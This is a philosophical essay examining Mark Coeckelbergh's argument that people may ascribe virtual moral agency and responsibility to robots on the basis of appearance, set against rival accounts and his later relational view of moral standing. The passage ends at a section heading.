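# Mark Coeckelbergh on virtual moral agency and the appearance of artificial agents

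## The accounts of machine agency that Coeckelbergh rejected

The Belgian philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh introduced the concept of virtual moral agency to the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009). The concept applies to machines that appear to act freely, to reason and to tell right from wrong. He argued that people may ascribe a matching "virtual" responsibility to such machines, whatever goes on inside them. Coeckelbergh was at the University of Twente in the Netherlands when he wrote the paper and is now Professor of Philosophy of Media and Technology at the University of Vienna.

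Coeckelbergh sent the paper to the journal *AI & Society* in June 2008. He took up a question already in dispute: can a robot be a moral agent, and is the designer, the user or the robot itself responsible for what it does? Standard answers held the designer responsible, but that was harder to accept for software that learns. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raised the question for computer scientists of whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour.

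### Agency, responsibility and standing

An agent is a being that can act, and philosophers usually reserve the word "act" for behaviour that comes from a mental state such as a desire or a decision. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) gives the example of John, who drinks milk because he fears that he is dehydrating and believes that the milk will quench his thirst. Drinking the milk is an action, but blinking because sand has got into his eye is mere behaviour.

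Moral agency is the narrower capacity to act in ways for which others can hold one morally responsible. Holding someone morally responsible means treating their conduct as open to praise or blame, and sometimes to reward or punishment. A being has moral standing, which philosophers also call moral patiency, if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. Most people think that a newborn baby has moral standing, but they don't blame it for crying at night.

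A robot therefore raises two questions, whether it can be responsible for what it does and whether people owe it anything, and answering one need not settle the other. Writers of the time often took them together. Steve Torrance, two volumes earlier in the same journal, considered an "organic view" on which humanoid robots built on then-current computing can't be responsible for what they do and are owed nothing, largely because they are unlikely to be sentient. Coeckelbergh used the phrase "moral status" sometimes for agency and sometimes for something wider, but in 2009 he was mainly concerned with agency and responsibility.

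### The standard account

Coeckelbergh took what he called the standard account of moral agency from the philosopher Kenneth Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*. Himma starts with agency in general, which he attributes to dogs and people because they perform acts, but not to a tree that grows leaves. On this account, a sophisticated enough computer would be an artificial agent if the right kind of intentional states caused what it did.

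Moral agency requires two further capacities, the first of which is free choice. Himma holds that, at the very least, an agent must be the direct cause of its own behaviour. If A injects B with a drug that makes B uncontrollably angry, B has not freely chosen the resulting behaviour. Coeckelbergh adds that free choice requires the capacity to deliberate, and therefore reason.

The second capacity is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down into several abilities. An agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and grasp basic principles, such as the rule against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. The agent must also recognize which facts make a rule apply (that a gun is loaded and pointed at someone's head, for example) and apply the rule correctly in clear cases. These demanding requirements explain why people do not punish someone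 whose psychosis prevents them from understanding what they did.

Neither capacity explicitly includes consciousness, but Himma argues that both presuppose it because praise and punishment make sense only as responses to a being that can feel things like pride and shame. In his summary, Coeckelbergh lists consciousness and self-consciousness as a precondition within the standard account, whereas Himma first presents the two capacities as the generally accepted conditions, "necessary and jointly sufficient", and then investigates the role of consciousness.

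The difference matters because a philosopher can accept the capacities and deny the precondition, as Jen Semler does in a paper for the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*. According to a summary by the MINT Lab, a research group that works on the philosophy of AI, she argues that a being without consciousness could act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. If she is right, machines could meet something close to the standard account. That account would also be less exposed to the objection that Coeckelbergh went on to make, since these capacities are easier to observe in what a being does than consciousness is.

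### The problem of other minds

That objection starts from the old problem of other minds, which is the difficulty of justifying the belief that any being other than oneself has a mind. Each person knows their own thoughts and feelings directly but can observe only the words and movements of others. Himma concedes that philosophers have not solved the problem even for human beings. Coeckelbergh uses this concession against him, asking how anyone could show that a robot is conscious if nobody can show that a neighbour is.

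Coeckelbergh's objection to the standard account is mainly practical. Even if a machine could in principle have free will and consciousness, someone who has to decide about a particular machine today has no way to find out whether it does. He believes that the standard account demands proof, and that without it even an intelligent robot that committed mass murder would stay entirely outside the moral sphere. He sees the same problem with some human cases, such as very young children and criminals diagnosed with psychopathy. He thinks that morality also requires imagination, the ability to picture consequences and to put oneself in another's place, but adding imagination to the account would not solve the problem, because it too goes on in the mind.

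The argument is weak where it demands proof. Himma's conditions state what a moral agent has to be, but they set no standard of evidence for deciding who is one. A banknote is genuine because of where it was printed, yet shopkeepers judge that by its look and feel and are usually right. A defender of the standard account can similarly treat behaviour as fallible evidence of a mind. This evidence is good for other people, who share our kind of body and upbringing, but much poorer for robots, because engineers can set out to produce the behaviour without the mind. So Coeckelbergh identifies a real difficulty, but it is narrower than he claims. The standard account gives little guidance about machines, but it can still settle some cases.

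He has a second complaint, and he makes it with a speed bump. A speed bump has no mental states, so on the standard account it is not an agent of any kind. Yet it changes how people drive. One can say that somebody else, a traffic planner for instance, intended to slow the cars down and delegated that intention to the bump. Responsibility would then pass back to the planner. Coeckelbergh replies that artefacts always can have effects that nobody expected, so that in practice people cannot refer everything to the designer. An ambulance that brakes for the bump and arrives late might be a case. (People do blame designers for side effects that they ought to have foreseen, so the reply covers only part of the ground.)

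If a humanoid robot stood in the road in place of the bump, and nobody could show that it had a mind, the standard account would also class it as a mindless thing and place any responsibility elsewhere. Coeckelbergh thought this left out something that anyone who met the robot would notice. He examined three attempts to improve on the standard account.

### Agents without minds

The most technical of them removes the mind from the definition of agency. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, both then at Oxford, proposed in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a system is an agent if it meets three criteria:

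- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which it changes state.

Whether a system meets them depends on the "level of abstraction", which is the set of observable features someone chooses to describe it by. Donald Michie's machine for learning noughts and crosses, made of matchboxes and coloured beads, illustrates their approach. The machine picks a bead at random to make each move, and after each game the operator adds or removes beads according to the result. Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, but someone who watches a whole tournament sees the play improve, so at that level the machine adapts and counts as an agent. Someone who can also look into the boxes sees only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level it is not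 an agent.

Floridi and Sanders define a *moral* agent as one whose actions can cause moral good or evil. It does not need free will, mental states or responsibility. This definition relies on a distinction between accountability and responsibility. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome, and it is responsible only if it also had the right intentions. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried child is accountable for the rescue, even though the search is a game to the dog. People can likewise repair, isolate or delete a harmful program without supposing that it deserves blame.

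This notion is weaker than the usual one, in which a moral agent that nobody can hold responsible is a contradiction. Floridi and Sanders accept that they have widened the class of moral agents and call this the "cost" of their approach. Coeckelbergh calls it lowering the threshold for moral agency. His use of "threshold" could be confusing, because in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* the word means the line between a good agent and an evil one.

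A concrete speed bump fails their test at any ordinary level of description, because it does nothing unless a car drives over it and it never learns. A humanoid robot that learns from experience passes. Their account therefore distinguishes the robot from the speed bump, which the standard account failed to do. Oddly, though, an email filter that learns its user's preferences also passes, since having a face makes no difference to the result.

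Coeckelbergh's stated objections are about method. Floridi and Sanders present their analysis as free of anthropocentrism, the habit of taking human beings as the measure. Coeckelbergh answers that "system" is a human label, applied to things mostly made by people. This seems to me the weaker of his two points, and it relies on an ambiguity. People can write a description without using human beings as its model, as the three criteria show.

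His other, more basic objection is that Floridi and Sanders practise a "philosophy of suspicion", in which experts tell ordinary people that their sense of who is a moral agent is an illusion and that the technical description shows how things really are. He argues that Floridi and Sanders thereby assume full access to reality, as do the philosophers of mind they criticise. The charge is hard to reconcile with *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, in which Floridi and Sanders make agency depend on how one chooses to describe a system and recommend their method because it avoids the question of what mental states a machine has. That is close to the agnosticism Coeckelbergh favours. The remaining disagreement is over whether the features that count should be chosen by an analyst who fixes three criteria in advance or by the people who deal with the machine.

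Coeckelbergh also says in a footnote that he will not fully examine the distinction between accountability and responsibility. This leaves his case against them incomplete on the most important point, because the distinction is the part of their view that bears most directly on who answers for what a robot does.

### Things that act on people and things that people value

The two remaining accounts apply the word "moral" to artefacts whether or not they are agents in Floridi and Sanders's sense. The philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek did so in *What Things Do* (2005), drawing on the French sociologist Bruno Latour. According to Brey, Latour holds that a police officer, a street sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same rule about driving slowly, so a society's morality is partly in its things. Verbeek speaks of the "morality of artefacts", meaning that things have moral consequences,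 some of which designers delegated to them and some of which nobody intended.

On this account the speed bump is a moral thing, because it makes people drive more safely. Coeckelbergh sees no good objection, at first sight, to calling it moral in that limited sense, but he objects to inferring agency from it. A thing does not become responsible by affecting people, and nobody wants to say that a speed bump is "responsible" for slowing the traffic. He also thinks that Verbeek gives up the common intuition that morality has a special tie to human beings. That may overstate how far Verbeek departs from the intuition, since, as Brey notes, he rejects Latour's claim that people and things are on the same footing.

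Coeckelbergh's best objection to Verbeek's account is that it covers every artefact and so cannot explain why encountering a humanoid robot feels so different from driving over a speed bump. People experience the bump's effects without experiencing the bump as moral, but the robot strikes them as "more than a thing", as someone doing something to them.

Brey also thinks that talk of moral artefacts blurs an important line, but he draws it elsewhere, between things that can deliberate morally and things that can't. People can build, redesign or remove a speed bump, but they can't argue with it as they can with a person. Brey would call the bump a "moral factor", his term for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome, and would leave responsibility with human beings. He would class a robot that looked human but could not deliberate with the speed bump. For Coeckelbergh, the way the robot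 appears to the people who meet it is enough to set it apart from the bump.

On Coeckelbergh's reading, Lorenzo Magnani argues in *Morality in a Technological World* (2007) that artefacts become moral because people give them value. Residents who campaigned for years to get a speed bump outside a school, for example, may value it a great deal. Coeckelbergh replies that this is the wrong sense of "moral" for explaining moral agency. To call something a moral agent is to comment on what it does, or seems to do, while the value people place on it concerns what they do to it. He cannot see how being valued could be a reason to hold an object responsible. The reply is sound. Read this way, Magnani's idea bears more on moral standing than on agency, and it falls short even there, since the residents may value the bump only for the sake of their children.

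Coeckelbergh objects that Verbeek's and Magnani's accounts both still depend on knowing what is really in somebody's mind. That mind now belongs to the designer, whose intentions the artefact carries, or to the people who value the artefact, but we have no better access to their minds than to a machine's. The objection only partly works against Verbeek, because nobody intended some of the consequences he counts. We can trace such consequences of a speed bump by watching the traffic, without knowing what the planner was thinking. Coeckelbergh also thought that none of the accounts adequately explained why a humanoid robot seems to be an agent when a speed bump does not, and he proposed to start from that appearance.

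## The argument for virtual agency and virtual responsibility, 2009 to 2010

Instead of defining agency and then checking which things have it, Coeckelbergh starts from what people already do. They blame their colleagues, scold their dogs and may one day love robots, all without access to anyone else's mind, and he asks what could justify this. He doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it goes roughly like this:

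1. Nobody can inspect another being's mind to find out whether it is conscious or has free will.
2. In daily life and in court, people hold each other responsible anyway, and they go by how others appear to them.
3. This practice works well enough to sustain moral life.
4. So appearance is a good enough basis for holding a human being responsible.
5. A basis that is good enough for human beings is good enough for machines.
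6. So if a machine appears to be free, rational and able to tell right from wrong, people may hold it responsible on the same basis, in proportion to the features it appears to have.

He supports the second step with examples from ordinary life. A man could wonder whether his wife is a robot or his neighbour a projection of his own mind, but if he did so often, others would rightly think him mad. Some murder trials depend on whether the defendant was responsible for what he did. According to Coeckelbergh, people judge this by how the defendant appears to them and by trying to imagine themselves in his place, not by looking for free will inside him. On the third step, he thinks social life would "freeze to death" if people had to get their concepts and facts right before they dealt with each other.

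"Virtual agency" is agency that people ascribe on this basis. A robot vacuum cleaner that seems to want to get past a chair leg might have a little of it. Virtual moral agency requires the fuller appearance described in the sixth step, and virtual responsibility depends on it. Coeckelbergh also applies "virtual" to the responsibility that people ascribe to each other, so the term does not mean that the agent exists in a computer.

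Coeckelbergh suggests staying agnostic about what machines really are, including whether they are conscious. Himma thought that philosophers had to work out what free will is before engineers could model it. Coeckelbergh reverses this order. He thinks that people must first build machines that seem free, or at least imagine them, and see how others treat them. If some people really began to love robots, for example, philosophers would have to rethink the concept of love.

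Psychologists have evidence for the descriptive part of Coeckelbergh's conclusion. *Robots and AI are not one moral category* reports that people infer minds from cues, roughly by judging how much a thing can feel and how much it can do, and that these impressions predict their moral responses. This evidence doesn't show that the responses are justified. Coeckelbergh claims that they are, and that his approach can be used to distinguish good ascriptions of responsibility from bad ones.

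He did not think any robot of the time qualified, and he doubted that anyone would build one that did, at least in the near future. The paper is not quite consistent on this point, because he says at one point that people already treat some animals, and perhaps some advanced robots, as moral agents, but on the next page he says that neither pets nor current robots appear that way to him or to most people. If the later remark is right, existing dealings with non-humans support only virtual agency, and the case for holding machines responsible has to come from how people treat each other.

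### Whether people go by appearance alone

The second step could mean that people treat appearance as evidence of a mind, or that only appearance matters to them, whether or not there is a mind behind it. Coeckelbergh needs the latter, stronger claim because he concludes that ascriptions of agency and responsibility are "in practice, independent of the real".

The usual replies to the problem of other minds fit the weaker claim better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* lists an argument by analogy from one's own case, the view that minds are the best explanation of how people behave, and the more recent view that people's reports of their own mental states are a basic source of knowledge. Philosophers disagree about whether any of these replies succeeds, and even about whether there is a problem. But if one does succeed, people know a good deal about each other's minds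 without being able to inspect them.

Lawyers also describe their work in terms of mental states. *Intention, Action and States of Mind* quotes a 1989 draft criminal code that defines intention as a "state of mind with which a person acts", and discusses how lawyers prove such states from the conduct that typically reveals them. Kurek (2023), in *Mindreading in Law*, holds that deciding whether someone is legally responsible involves reasoning about their mental states. Outside the law, Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, describe an experiment about moral judgments of killing one person to save others. Even participants who judged the act right thought badly of the character of someone who *desired* to do it.

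Coeckelbergh answers the legal point by saying that the law "pretends to go for reality, but it can only reach appearance". He is right that jurors can observe only what witnesses and defendants say and do. But palaeontologists can observe only bones and footprints, and they use them to study dinosaurs. In the practice he appeals to, people seem to care what others really intended and to use appearance to find out. That gives his conclusion less support than it needs, because a machine's appearance would then count only as far as it was good evidence.

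### The theatre and artificial performance

His own model for the practice is the theatre. A good actor really appears to have the character's desires and beliefs, and the audience does not ask whether he has them. Coeckelbergh thinks people mostly don't ask this outside the theatre either. In this model, robots are new players in social life, and the people already on stage have to improvise or write parts for them. He points out that people already treat animals according to their masks, some "like princes, others like raw materials". He doesn't defend this, and he thinks people who notice how much depends on masks can write a better play, for instance by trying to imagine how things look from behind another's mask.

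The theatre analogy shows how much people can do without checking what lies behind a performance. But audiences ignore an actor's real intentions because they make no practical difference. If a stage dagger turned out to be sharp and an actor died, people would want to know whether the man holding it knew it was sharp.

Coeckelbergh also draws the lesson for engineers that an artificial agent's "artificial performance", meaning how well it produces the appearance of agency, matters more morally than its artificial intelligence. He judges this performance against the traditional ideal of a free, self-conscious and rational agent, to which he adds moral sensitivity and imagination. This ideal is demanding, and some humans fail to meet it at times. But designers have an easier task than on the standard account, because the machine does not need a real mind.

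Coeckelbergh reads two thought experiments in the same spirit. In Alan Turing's test, a machine succeeds if a person conversing with it can't tell it from a human being. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols to produce replies that convince Chinese speakers outside. Searle concluded that producing the right replies is not enough for understanding. Coeckelbergh can accept this because he is concerned with how the thing appears to those who deal with it rather than with what is "really" in the room.

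### A military robot in three versions

Coeckelbergh asks whether a military robot is responsible for shooting people. For example, a robot guarding a checkpoint might kill an unarmed driver who did not stop.

If the robot is the kind that armies had in 2009, it may look as though it is trying to hit the car, and so have virtual agency. But its aims will not look freely chosen, and it will not seem to have considered whether shooting was wrong. People should then blame the users and the designers. Coeckelbergh says these people must prove that they were *not* responsible, because human beings appear at first sight to be responsible agents. His assumption about the technology was common. In *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), the philosopher Colin Allen said that engineers were a long way from building artificial moral agents with sophisticated decision-making. The case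 of the 2009 robot does not test Coeckelbergh's argument much, since people are also to blame on the standard account.

Suppose a future robot hesitates, calls out a warning and fires. Afterwards it explains that it took the driver for an attacker, and it seems shaken to learn otherwise. Coeckelbergh holds that people should ascribe moral agency and responsibility to this robot, whether or not it really has the capacities it appears to have. They can then ask whether it appears to share responsibility with others, such as the officer who posted it there.

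Coeckelbergh gives no method for dividing the responsibility. Designers can choose how their machines appear, so a manufacturer could reduce its own share of the blame by giving the robot a troubled voice. He could reply that the robot's responsibility takes nothing away from the manufacturer's, but then it is unclear what difference it makes to hold the robot responsible. He also drops the word "virtual" in this passage, where the reader most needs to know whether virtual responsibility can replace the ordinary kind. In the title of a paper on military robots published two years later, he wrote that the ethics of the subject "is not (necessarily) about robots".

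A third version, which Coeckelbergh does not discuss, would be a harder test. The robot says and does the same things as in the second version, but a soldier in a distant control room secretly chooses every word and every shot. Nobody at the checkpoint could tell the two robots apart. If responsibility depends only on appearance, this robot is as responsible as the second one. Yet almost anyone who found out about the soldier would stop blaming the robot and blame the soldier.

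The natural reply is that people rightly change their verdict because the robot now looks like a puppet. This explains why they change it, but not why they would also say they had been *wrong* before. If nobody ever finds out, the soldier has got away with a killing, but it is hard to see what he has got away with if appearance is all we have to judge by.

Coeckelbergh himself relies on a fact of this kind elsewhere in the paper. He argues that people in a virtual world may hold a "robot avatar" virtually responsible, and he defines a robot avatar as one run by software and "not connected to a real human being". Players cannot always see whether an avatar is connected to a human, especially since, as he says, designers try to create the illusion of a real human agent.

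Coeckelbergh could deal with the soldier by amending his argument slightly, so that people judge minds by appearance and investigate everything else in the ordinary way. The first step of the argument gives people a reason to set aside only facts that nobody can find out, such as what goes on in other minds. But an engineer could find out who steers a robot by tracing the radio link.

The amendment creates a difficulty, because people can also largely investigate how a machine works. If an engineer opened up the second robot and found that its regret was a recording that played after every shot, that would surely matter too. *Robots and AI are not one moral category* notes that scientists who discuss machine consciousness want to know which functions and architectures would count as evidence, and do not want to rely on surface behaviour. The comparison with human beings in the fifth step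 is therefore weaker than it looks, since people have to judge their neighbours by appearance but can often examine how a machine works.

### What makes one perception better than another

The same difficulty affects Coeckelbergh's claim that people can use his approach to tell good ascriptions from bad ones. He says nobody can know whether a criminal had free will at the moment of the deed, but people can reconstruct the scene, go over the history between criminal and victim, and imagine what each was thinking. He considers some of these reconstructions "more adequate than others". If "more adequate" means closer to what the criminal really intended, he is again using hidden mental states as the standard for judging ascriptions.

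Coeckelbergh hints at another meaning of "adequate" when he says that courts reach conclusions that society more or less accepts. But social acceptance can't be enough, since societies have accepted many verdicts against innocent people. A better suggestion would be that a perception is adequate if it holds up when people look for longer and from more sides. This explains why finding the soldier in the control room improves on what the witnesses saw, but it doesn't help when the deception is perfect.

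Fairness gives Coeckelbergh another basis for criticizing how people judge others' mental states. Kupfer and colleagues point out that people's opinion of someone's character can shape the mental states they perceive in that person. Suppose that jurors see malice when a man they dislike breaks a window, but an accident when a man they like does the same. One can criticize them for inconsistency without knowing what either man was thinking. But jurors who judged both men the same way could still be wrong about what they were thinking.

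So part of his remark makes sense without assuming any hidden facts. The simplest explanation of the rest is that some perceptions are more likely to be true than others. If Coeckelbergh accepted this, he could still hold that appearance is the only evidence anyone has, but he could not say that a robot is responsible regardless of what it really is, because holding it responsible could be a mistake even if it fitted all the appearances.

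### Virtual blame and punishment

Coeckelbergh holds that if virtual responsibility leads to anything, it should lead to virtual blame and punishment. Himma had argued that punishment requires the ability to produce an unpleasant mental state. For virtual punishment, the appearance of such a state is enough, which avoids the objection that a machine can't feel pain. Engineers could build robots that look unhappy when someone tells them off, and a telling-off would often be enough punishment. The punishment has to produce a convincing appearance of suffering, or sometimes of regret. Coeckelbergh does not want it to be merely symbolic, because a symbol would presuppose a link to something real.

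Coeckelbergh then asks what good punishing a robot would do, and finds very little. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their crimes. He finds this hard to justify even for human beings, though he thinks a desire for revenge or a sense of grievance may explain it. Punishing a robot might satisfy those feelings without necessarily harming anyone, but that is a benefit only to someone who already thinks satisfying them is good. Consequentialists justify punishment by its results, such as preventing crime. He thinks the evidence for those results is weak for humans and no better for machines. The main task is to make sure that machines benefit people and don't harm them. A show of suffering would not help with that, and he suspects it would make society less humane.

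His definitions also create a problem for human punishment. If people can only ascribe virtual responsibility, even to each other, and virtual responsibility permits only virtual punishment, then nobody should go to prison, which is a real punishment. Coeckelbergh does say that people should not "really" punish a human being, a dog or a robot to whom they ascribe virtual responsibility. But his advice to the courts is much milder. Since judges have only appearances to go by, and the arguments for punishment are weak, they should be very careful about deciding who is responsible and whether punishment is the best response. This advice is sensible, and a defender of the standard account could accept it.

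### Robots that appear to have emotions

The 2009 paper said little about emotion. Coeckelbergh took it up in *Moral Appearances* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2010). If morality depends on emotions, he argues, it seems that nobody can build a moral robot. Current robots have no consciousness, mental states or feelings, and it is unclear how anyone could establish that a robot had them. At most, engineers could program a robot to follow rules. He calls such a robot "psychopathic" and thinks it would be dangerous.

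Coeckelbergh draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view of emotions, which suggests why they might matter so much. For Nussbaum, an emotion is a kind of judgement that something outside one's control is very important to one's own flourishing. A father who is afraid for his daughter is partly judging that she matters. On this view, a being without emotions would miss much of what is at stake in a situation, however many rules it knew. Coeckelbergh wants to keep rules, but he agrees with Allen and his co-author Wendell Wallach that a list of commands is not enough. The commands will sometimes conflict, and working out all the consequences of an action takes more information than a machine or a person is likely to have.

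Since real emotions seem out of reach, Coeckelbergh proposes robots that *learn* to create the appearance of emotions and of being fully moral. He mentions Kismet, a robot that Cynthia Breazeal built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in a sense "raised" through social interaction, though he says this does not come close to how people learn morality. Because human morality also relies on such appearances, he finds the possible objection that they are deceptive less troubling than it first seems. He also makes the comparison with human beings more explicit than before, as a demand for consistency. In animal ethics, the same demand is known as the argument from marginal cases, which holds that if babies count morally although they can't reason, an inability to reason can't justify excluding animals.

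Morality may not need emotion in this way. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), which Coeckelbergh lists in his references, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argues that some autistic people have difficulty with empathy but don't share the psychopath's indifference to morality. If she is right, a lack of empathy can't by itself explain what is wrong with psychopaths, and a robot without feelings need not resemble a psychopath.

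A worse problem with the remedy is that merely displaying emotions does not help a robot notice what matters, which is how emotions were supposed to make it safer. Human psychopaths can be very good at seeming to care, which is part of what makes them dangerous. A military robot with a sorrowful face but no better judgement about whom to shoot would be no improvement on one with a blank face, and people might trust it more.

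Coeckelbergh can answer that appearing fully moral takes much more than a face. A robot would have to appear moral in everything it did, for years and in unplanned situations, and one that shot the wrong people would soon stop appearing moral. This is the better way to read his proposal, but it gives good conduct most of the role that he gave to emotion. It also reduces the contrast with robots that follow rules, since rules that produced the same conduct would be as safe. In *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems*, Allen proposed discussing a more modest question, whether machines with only part of the capacity for moral decision-making would be better than machines that are completely insensitive to ethics.

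## How appearance became part of a relational view of moral standing

A month after the paper on virtual agency came out, Coeckelbergh published a shorter one, *Personal Robots, Appearance, and Human Good* (2009), about living with robot pets, toys and sex robots. He complained that writers on the ethics of robots paid too much attention to what robots really are. David Levy, for instance, thought that how people should treat robots depended on whether the robots were conscious, so he looked for tests that could detect consciousness.

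Coeckelbergh proposed a turn "from mind to interaction" and from reality to appearance. Someone who followed his advice might study how a man in a nursing home responds to a robot's face, and whether the robot makes the man's life better. He was interested in the human being's experience, so he denied that his approach was behaviourism, the view that mental states are just observable patterns of behaviour.

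Coeckelbergh remained agnostic about machine minds but dropped the question of whether people may hold robots responsible. He focused instead on what robots do to people. He called this approach "self-consciously anthropocentric" and dismissed talk of moral robots with rights as fantasy.

A year later, in *Robot Rights?* (2010), he asked whether people owe robots moral consideration. He distinguished two kinds of argument that they do. Direct arguments appeal to the robot's own status, such as a claim that it can suffer. Indirect arguments appeal to the status of the human being, such as a claim that a boy who kicks a robot dog is learning to be cruel. Coeckelbergh thought both kinds depend on what something really is, and so are open to doubts about whether anyone can know it.

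Under the heading *Towards a social-relational approach*, Coeckelbergh tried to avoid these doubts by dropping the requirement that people know a robot's real features with certainty. They would only need to experience its features as they appear within a particular relation and the social structures around it. A robot seal that whimpers when dropped may seem hurt to a woman who has looked after it for a year, but may seem like a noisy toy to the technician who repairs it.

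Appearance still mattered when Coeckelbergh moved from moral agency to moral standing, but it now depended on who was looking and on their position in society. Relying on appearance also became riskier. Wrongly holding a robot responsible may let a human escape blame, but judging standing by appearance may lead people to ignore a creature that suffers without showing it. They could overlook any suffering in a lobster, for example, because lobsters do not whimper and few people have relationships with them.

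### The properties approach and its alternative

In his book *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), Coeckelbergh named the way of thinking he opposed the "properties approach". In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025), which he wrote with the American philosopher David Gunkel, it has three steps:

1. A certain property is sufficient for a certain moral status.
2. This entity has that property.
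3. So this entity has that moral status.

If the ability to suffer is sufficient for moral standing, and crabs can suffer, then crabs have moral standing. Peter Singer reasons this way about animals. Coeckelbergh doubts that anyone can be sure which property confers moral standing. He also doubts that anyone can be sure which beings have that property, since the usual candidates are hidden mental states.

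Gunkel reviewed the book in *Mark Coeckelbergh* (2013) and described its alternative as relational, phenomenological and transcendental. It is relational because it treats standing as arising between beings, and phenomenological because what matters morally is "not what the entity in question is, but how the entity appears". It is transcendental, Kant's word for an inquiry into what makes something possible, because Coeckelbergh wanted to know what has to be in place before anything can appear to have moral standing. He did not want to replace a theory of properties with a theory of relations that claimed to describe moral reality better.

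Language is one such condition. A person who calls a robot "it" and "the machine" already views it differently from a person who calls it "he" and "my companion". Social relations and technology are others. People on an industrial farm treat pigs as raw material without first asking whether pigs can suffer. Coeckelbergh also discusses the body, geography and religion. These conditions change slowly and nobody controls them, which is why he says that standing "grows".

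In *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013), he used this account to explain how people treat Paro, a robot seal for elderly people. Owners usually know very well that it is a machine, but they stroke it and take care not to drop it. On the properties approach, they are simply confused. Coeckelbergh argues that modern Western culture sorts the world into human beings and things, and so has no category for what the owners experience. This plausibly explains why they find the experience hard to describe. But a defender of the properties approach could accept this explanation, because a theory of what has moral standing does not have to explain why people stroke robot seals.

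Gunkel called the book a "paradigm shift in moral thinking", but according to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), Søraker had already argued for a relational theory of moral status in 2006 and applied it to information technology. Coeckelbergh's version was more reserved than his earlier work. In 2009 he had said that people were justified in ascribing virtual responsibility to machines that appeared human enough. By 2013 he took no position on whether robots have moral standing and addressed only how claims about it come to seem true or absurd.

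### Torrance's objection

In November 2012, Coeckelbergh reviewed Gunkel's book *The Machine Question*, published that year, in a review titled *David J. Gunkel* (2012). Gunkel doubted that anyone could find out whether an animal or a machine has an inner life. He turned instead to Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics begins when the "face" of another calls for a response, before we know what the other is. Levinas meant human faces, but Gunkel suggested that machines might have a face too.

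Coeckelbergh admired Gunkel's book but objected to its reliance on the problem of other minds. He took the objection from Steve Torrance, who had raised it at a conference that July. The objection was that Gunkel should not have used a Cartesian argument when he wanted to move away from Descartes's approach. Someone who asks how we can know that others have minds starts where Descartes did, certain only of their own thinking.

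Coeckelbergh didn't mention in the review that he had written the book Torrance was commenting on. He said so the following year in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, where he accepted that Torrance was right. He wrote that one could say he had defeated the standard approach on its own terms, but that he could not stop there. He now held that people who deal with another being already know something about it, mostly tacitly. A nurse may know that a patient is uncomfortable without being able to say how she knows. In his view, nobody needs absolute certainty, and within a relation there is no gap for an argument to bridge.

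The objection also applies to the 2009 paper on virtual agency. Coeckelbergh accused the standard account there of starting from "a kind of Cartesian 'mind' problem", but his own argument started from the same doubt. *The Moral Standing of Machines* cites several of the same works on moral agency but does not mention the 2009 paper, so it does not explain what happens to that paper's argument once the doubt is removed.

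The argument is weakened most in its step from human beings to machines, because people may have tacit knowledge about a neighbour that they lack about a robot. If so, a basis good enough for holding the neighbour responsible may not be good enough for holding the robot responsible.

Torrance's point also weakens the case against the properties approach. Once Coeckelbergh grants that people can know things about other beings without being certain, he has to say the same of a biologist who concludes from a crab's behaviour and nervous system that it probably feels pain. The biologist might be wrong about the crab, or about whether pain is what matters, but the mere possibility of error is no longer an objection.

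### From growing to declaring

Coeckelbergh also objected to Gunkel's claim in *The Machine Question* that "we, and we alone" are responsible for deciding who belongs to the moral community. He thought this gave people more control than they have and put human beings back at the centre, where Gunkel did not want them. In *The Moral Standing of Machines* he repeated that moral standing can "neither be declared nor decided" but has to grow.

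In 2023 Coeckelbergh gave declarations a central role in his account of moral status. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use words to do things as well as to describe them. A couple marry, for example, by saying their vows. John Searle extended the idea to institutions, arguing that a piece of paper is money because people collectively treat it as money. Coeckelbergh suggested that moral status works in a similar way, so that declarations of human rights help to create the rights they declare. Judith Butler had argued that people create gender through repeated acts, and Coeckelbergh drew on this to argue that one declaration is not enough. A declaration of human rights means little, for instance, if border guards never treat refugees as having rights.

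Coeckelbergh distinguished a strong version of this view from a weak one. On the strong version, moral status consists entirely of social facts that people create by speaking and acting. The weak version describes only how people establish moral status in society, and leaves open whether there is a moral truth beyond it. He doubted that the weak version was stable, because anyone who says what the moral truth is also does something by saying it. That is true, but it does not show that the weak version is unstable, because a statement can have effects without creating the fact it reports, as when a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes changes a patient's life.

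The change from 2013 is smaller than it looks. An individual still cannot give a robot moral standing by announcing it, because the announcement has to make sense to a community, and that depends partly on the conditions Coeckelbergh described in 2012. But he now uses collective agreement to explain part of what he had previously explained by growth.

*Is moral status done with words?* (2024) replies that individual declarations of moral status are likely to fail because they do not follow the conventions of moral discourse, and that appealing to declarations is unnecessary. A registrar can marry people because everyone knows what a registrar may do and which words count, but nobody holds a comparable office for moral standing. An activist who says that octopuses matter usually offers reasons, such as evidence that they feel pain, and hopes to convince people of something that was already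 true. Coeckelbergh's account fits legal rights much better, since a parliament can create those by declaring them.

### Whether properties come back

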